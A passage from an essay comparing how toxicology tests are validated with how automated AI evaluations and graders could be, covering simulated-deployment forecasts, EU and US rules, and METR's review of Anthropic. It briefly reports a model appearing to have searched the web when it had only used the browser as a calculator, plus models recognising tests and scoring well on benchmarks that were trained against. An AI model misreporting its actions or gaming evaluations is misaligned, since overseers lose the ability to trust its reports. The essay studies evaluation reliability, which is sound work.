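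The second test also loses its value once developers optimise against it. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to score more than 50 attempts. The best reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was now the target, it would take a third test to show that the 65% reflected better behaviour.

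**Tests built from real use.** Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in those replies, and the researchers used the counts to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They could then check the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, much as toxicologists freeze a method before a validation. (They had, however, updated the method after the model's release.)

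The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. The simulation also predicted changes in misbehaviour better than an older test made of prompts that had caused problems in the past. In 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the older test seven times.

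It was less good at predicting exact rates, and overall did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. For one fault, using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for the answer, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which developers may be able to fix.

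Accurate forecasts don't show that the graders are accurate. The same graders score the simulated and the real replies, so a grader that misses half of all deceptive replies will miss half in both, and the forecast will look perfect. People still have to check the graders separately.

Simulations based on past conversations can also miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Past conversations may not cover new abilities. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore describes the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

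OpenAI says in a related post that companies usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead. Forecasts based on these chats were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.75 for recent private data. The public chats may be good enough for finding the most common faults, but the forecasts would often be too imprecise to show whether a new model was slightly better than the last.

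**Comparing the proxy with people again.** Human labels can show that training has made a grader less sensitive, but only if people also read replies the grader has passed. Before training, a random sample of 2,000 replies that the pharmacy's grader had passed would contain about two faulty ones. In the case where training had reworded 40 of the failures, a new sample of the same size would contain about ten or eleven. The pharmacy should therefore collect new labels after each round of training against the grader, even if the grader itself hasn't changed.

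A developer also has to repeat studies of what people do with the system to learn whether higher scores still lead to better outcomes, and these studies take months. Participants send the system ordinary messages, which should make the test harder to recognise. But a trial with 150 participants is too small to find a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, and nobody can ethically run a trial in which a model could cause a real catastrophe.

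## Who reviews the evidence and who accepts the test

Developers of a test usually collect much of the evidence for it, and they want the test to succeed. In the EU, outside scientists therefore judge whether the evidence is good enough, and regulators then decide whether companies may use the test to meet a legal requirement.

### From submission to legal use

A new method normally goes through these steps:

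1. EURL ECVAM assesses the developer's submission.
2. It asks regulators in the member states, through a network called PARERE, whether the method would be useful to them.
3. Laboratories carry out the validation study. EURL ECVAM can organise this with EU-NETVAL, a network of European validation laboratories, or the developer can submit studies that already exist.
4. The EURL ECVAM Scientific Advisory Committee (ESAC), a panel of outside scientists, reviews the study and publishes an opinion.
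5. EURL ECVAM issues a recommendation on how to use the method and what evidence is still missing.
6. A member country or the European Commission proposes a test guideline to the OECD, whose national coordinators must approve it by consensus.

Under a 1981 agreement on the mutual acceptance of data, regulators in each OECD member country have to accept data from the others if the laboratory followed an OECD guideline and a set of quality rules called Good Laboratory Practice. A company that sells a chemical in 20 member countries can therefore test it once, though each country still decides which tests to require and how to interpret the results. The quality rules date from the 1970s and were a response to fraudulent data.

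### ESAC's review of two skin tests

*ESAC Opinion on the Scientific Validity of the RS Comet and RSMN* (Clewell, Corsini and colleagues, 2025) reviews two tests for DNA damage on lab-grown human skin. The Comet test detects broken DNA strands, and the micronucleus test detects cells with broken chromosomes or the wrong number of them.

Companies first run standard tests on bacteria and simple cell cultures, which wrongly flag some harmless chemicals. The skin tests are meant to show which flagged chemicals are harmful when people put them on their skin. According to the Joint Research Centre's record of the micronucleus test, the developer proposed it to replace follow-up animal tests, which EU law forbids for cosmetics.

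Laboratories collected the data over more than ten years before the formal review began, and the review then took almost four more. The starting date in the next table comes from the Joint Research Centre's record of the Comet test.

| Date | Step | Months since submission |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | EURL ECVAM receives the full submission | 0 |
| February 2023 | EURL ECVAM asks ESAC for an opinion | 21 |
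| December 2023 | A sub-group of ESAC agrees on a first draft | 31 |
| May 2024 | The sub-group approves its final draft | 36 |
| January 2025 | ESAC endorses the opinion | 44 |

Almost half of the 44 months had passed before ESAC received the request.

ESAC found many faults in the evidence. The laboratories had changed the study design several times and tested too few chemicals, some of them in only one laboratory. They had used a single chemical to check whether a new laboratory could learn the Comet test. The choice of chemicals didn't fit the tests' purpose. Companies will use the skin tests only after a positive result in a standard test, so ESAC wanted more chemicals that had given true or false positives. Experts outside the study had assigned the chemicals to groups, and the submission didn't give their reasons.

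ESAC still accepted both tests, partly by limiting what companies may conclude from them. Some chemicals damage DNA only after the body converts them into something else. The Comet test detected four of the seven such chemicals, and the micronucleus test gave inconsistent results for them. Together, the two tests classified six of the seven correctly. The developers had wanted companies to use whichever skin test matched the earlier positive result. ESAC recommended that companies also run the other test if the first skin test is negative, and treat a positive result in either as evidence of DNA damage.

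This rule reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If each test clears 80% of harmless chemicals and the tests' errors are independent, only 64% of harmless chemicals will pass both. The evidence for the benefit is also weak, because six out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

ESAC excluded one of its nine members from the review because of a conflict of interest. Seven of the other eight formed the sub-group that wrote the detailed reports, so only one of the people who endorsed the opinion had not helped to prepare it. ESAC runs no experiments, and private sponsors had paid for most of the validation, so the independent reviewers relied on data that were not independent. The main safeguard was that ESAC published its criticisms with its conclusions, and most of the data had already appeared in journals, so other toxicologists can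 check whether they agree with the verdict.

### Why acceptance takes years

Many toxicologists and companies complain that this process is too slow. Harrill lists ordinary reasons for delay: key staff leave, equipment becomes unavailable, budgets don't allow for changing timetables, and chemicals are hard to ship across borders. Ring trials are often not the cause, as the history of the skin allergy tests showed.

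Funding is a persistent problem. An average validation study costs $300,000 to $500,000, and nobody is obliged to pay for it. The European Commission fully funded early validations, including the skin irritation study. Public and private sponsors later shared the costs, and private sponsors now pay for a growing number of studies, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. In a recent EU exercise on tests for thyroid disruption, the laboratories covered their own costs. After a workshop in 2022 and 2023, the OECD called on its members for "urgent mobilisation" of resources to show that methods developed in one laboratory are reliable.

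The OECD is revising Guidance Document 34, its 2005 guide to validation, partly in response to these complaints. ESTIV expects the revision to give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation, peer review and a guideline, and more practical advice on training new laboratories. It will also cover fixed combinations of tests and refer to existing OECD principles on access to patented or otherwise protected parts of a method. Harrill's diagram of the existing procedure has two independent reviews, while the diagram with readiness criteria has one. The revision began in 2023 and should finish in 2027.

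The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a faster route for drug development. It can qualify a method for a stated use without waiting for international consensus, but other countries don't have to accept the result. More than 16 submissions were active in early 2026. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes draft guidance from March 2026 with four requirements: a defined regulatory use, relevance to human biology, a well-characterised technique, and results good enough to support the decision.

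### What AI laws and standards require

None of the main AI laws and standards requires a developer to show that an automated test matches the human test or real-world outcome it stands in for.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most powerful ones. Under Article 55, they must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and carry out adversarial testing. The article doesn't name a body that decides whether a protocol is good enough. A developer could therefore follow a standard protocol whose results nobody has ever compared with anything else.

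The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act, goes further. It calls for reproducible evaluations with internal and external validity. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory can support a claim of external validity by, for example, documenting how the test differs from real use, which is useful but doesn't measure how much the difference matters. A developer could describe exactly how exam questions differ from patients' messages without discovering, as Bean and colleagues did, how poorly exam scores predict patients' results.

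The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This would help expose a developer that had misreported its results. However, if the Office reran the developer's benchmark and got the same score, this would confirm only that the score was reliable. To find out whether the score was relevant, the Office would need a study with people or some other reference.

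American guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and took comments on them until March 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A second NIST draft, from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). An OECD guideline, by contrast, makes every laboratory run the same test.

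PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also begun to test models on data that developers haven't seen. This makes it harder for a model to score well from memory, but the test may still be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure.

The international network of government AI institutes, now called NAAIMES, published its own best practices in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret the results, which are most of what validation deals with, and it also leaves out red-teaming.

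In December 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in drug trials. It was the first AI tool to go through the agency's qualification process for drug development. Regulators can therefore review an automated grader much as they review a laboratory test, at least when the grader's purpose is narrow and experts already do the same job.

### What an outside reviewer can see

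AI developers often build a test, run it on their own model and publish the result. Some have begun to let outsiders examine their evidence. METR, which ran the study of software maintainers, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

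METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An index built from many benchmarks gave a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also used evidence from outside the benchmarks, but readers can't see most of it, so they can't judge how much it should narrow the range.

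The access revealed details missing from the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic was less certain in private than its public wording suggested. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

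Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify where they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk under review, but it also suits Anthropic commercially.

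Said and Sani published enough figures for readers to recalculate their grader's error rates. Outside readers can't make this basic check on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Redaction doesn't always weaken an outside review this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

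METR also depended on Anthropic for information, and the company could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews, much as ESAC worked from the developers' files. But ESAC is a standing committee that advises a public body, while Anthropic selects its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

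An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return still has a reason to avoid offending it. So far, this doesn't seem to have stopped METR from voicing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR greater access. A less cooperative company could be harder to review, and METR has said that its earlier practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

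Greater access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. ESAC's sub-group, by contrast, could work through the seven modules and say what was missing from each. If AI developers had to submit a similar file for each important proxy, a reviewer could at least report that a part was missing, such as the applicability domain, even if the underlying data had to stay secret. Reviewers appointed by a regulator could see the confidential data, so that the company would not control both the evidence and who sees it.

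### The cost of waiting

A developer that releases a new model every four months will release 11 during the 44 months that ESAC's opinion took. By then, the developer may no longer need either the test or the model the validators tried it on.

Waiting also keeps the old test in use, and the old test may be worse. The FDA gives the example of TGN1412, an antibody that caused no harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006, all six volunteers who received it suffered a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys and people. The FDA says that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. This is a good reason to let new tests compete with animal tests, but tests on human cells still need to be checked before they are accepted. According to its title, one study that the FDA cites in support found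 that tests on whole blood predict the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

Human tests of AI can also be unreliable, so adopting an automated test before it is validated could reduce the number of missed failures. Suppose a system has 1,000 failures a year, experts miss 20% of them, and nobody knows whether a new automated test would miss 10% or 30%. If the new test is better, a developer that keeps using experts during a year of validation misses 100 more failures than it would have with the new test. If the new test is worse, a developer that adopts it immediately misses 100 more failures a year until it discovers the mistake. A developer that would discover the mistake within a year should therefore adopt the test immediately whenever the test is more likely than not to be better.

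Mistakes may last longer than that once human testing stops. If a wrong choice goes unnoticed for three years, it causes 300 extra misses, and immediate adoption makes sense only if the new test has at least a 75% chance of being better. This makes lighter rules easier to justify when some human testing continues. The calculation also treats all misses as equal, so lighter rules are hard to justify when a single miss could be catastrophic.

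### Three ways to keep up with new models

Three changes could make validation fast enough to be useful. They are inferences from practice in toxicology and medicine, and regulators could combine them.

Validators could approve the method once instead of revalidating it for every model, just as toxicology laboratories don't revalidate a skin test for each new chemical. Suppose a full study costs $400,000 and a small comparison with human judges costs $30,000, the second figure being invented for illustration. Ten full studies for ten models would cost $4 million, while one full study and ten small comparisons would cost $700,000. The small comparisons are necessary because a new model may fall outside the method's domain, recognise the test or have been trained against it. The method must also stay the same from one model to the next.

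A regulator could also accept a test provisionally, with an expiry date. EU medicines regulators do something similar when they authorise a drug on incomplete data for a year at a time and require the company to supply the rest. For the pharmacy's grader, pharmacists could read 100 randomly chosen replies a week that the grader had passed. If they found no faults in the first four weeks, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.75% of passed replies were faulty. If they had found three faults after 26 weeks, that limit would be about 0.3%. The developer could use the grader while gathering the evidence, and a bad grader would lose its approval after a fixed time.

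An expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to enforce it. By the end of the year, the developer may have let its human testers go, leaving the regulator to choose between renewing a poorly supported test and having no test. Provisional acceptance should require the developer to keep enough people to resume human testing, and approval should lapse automatically if the evidence doesn't arrive.

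The third approach is to require strong evidence only when a mistake would be serious. A developer that uses a grader to choose between drafts of a model could manage with a few hundred human labels. One that uses it to decide whether a model can help build a weapon would need a full validation, independent reviewers and a second team. This directs money and scarce experts to the most important decisions. But developers have an incentive to describe a use as low-stakes, and a grader approved for comparing drafts can easily end up being used for release decisions. Someone other than the developer should decide how high the stakes are, and the approval should name the permitted use, as an FDA qualification does.

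The highest level may also be impossible to reach for attacks that could kill many people, because no amount of review can make up for the lack of real outcomes to compare the test's results with. Until better evidence exists, a developer can use the automated test to look for more problems, but shouldn't treat a clean result as a reason to dismiss its experts or remove its safeguards.
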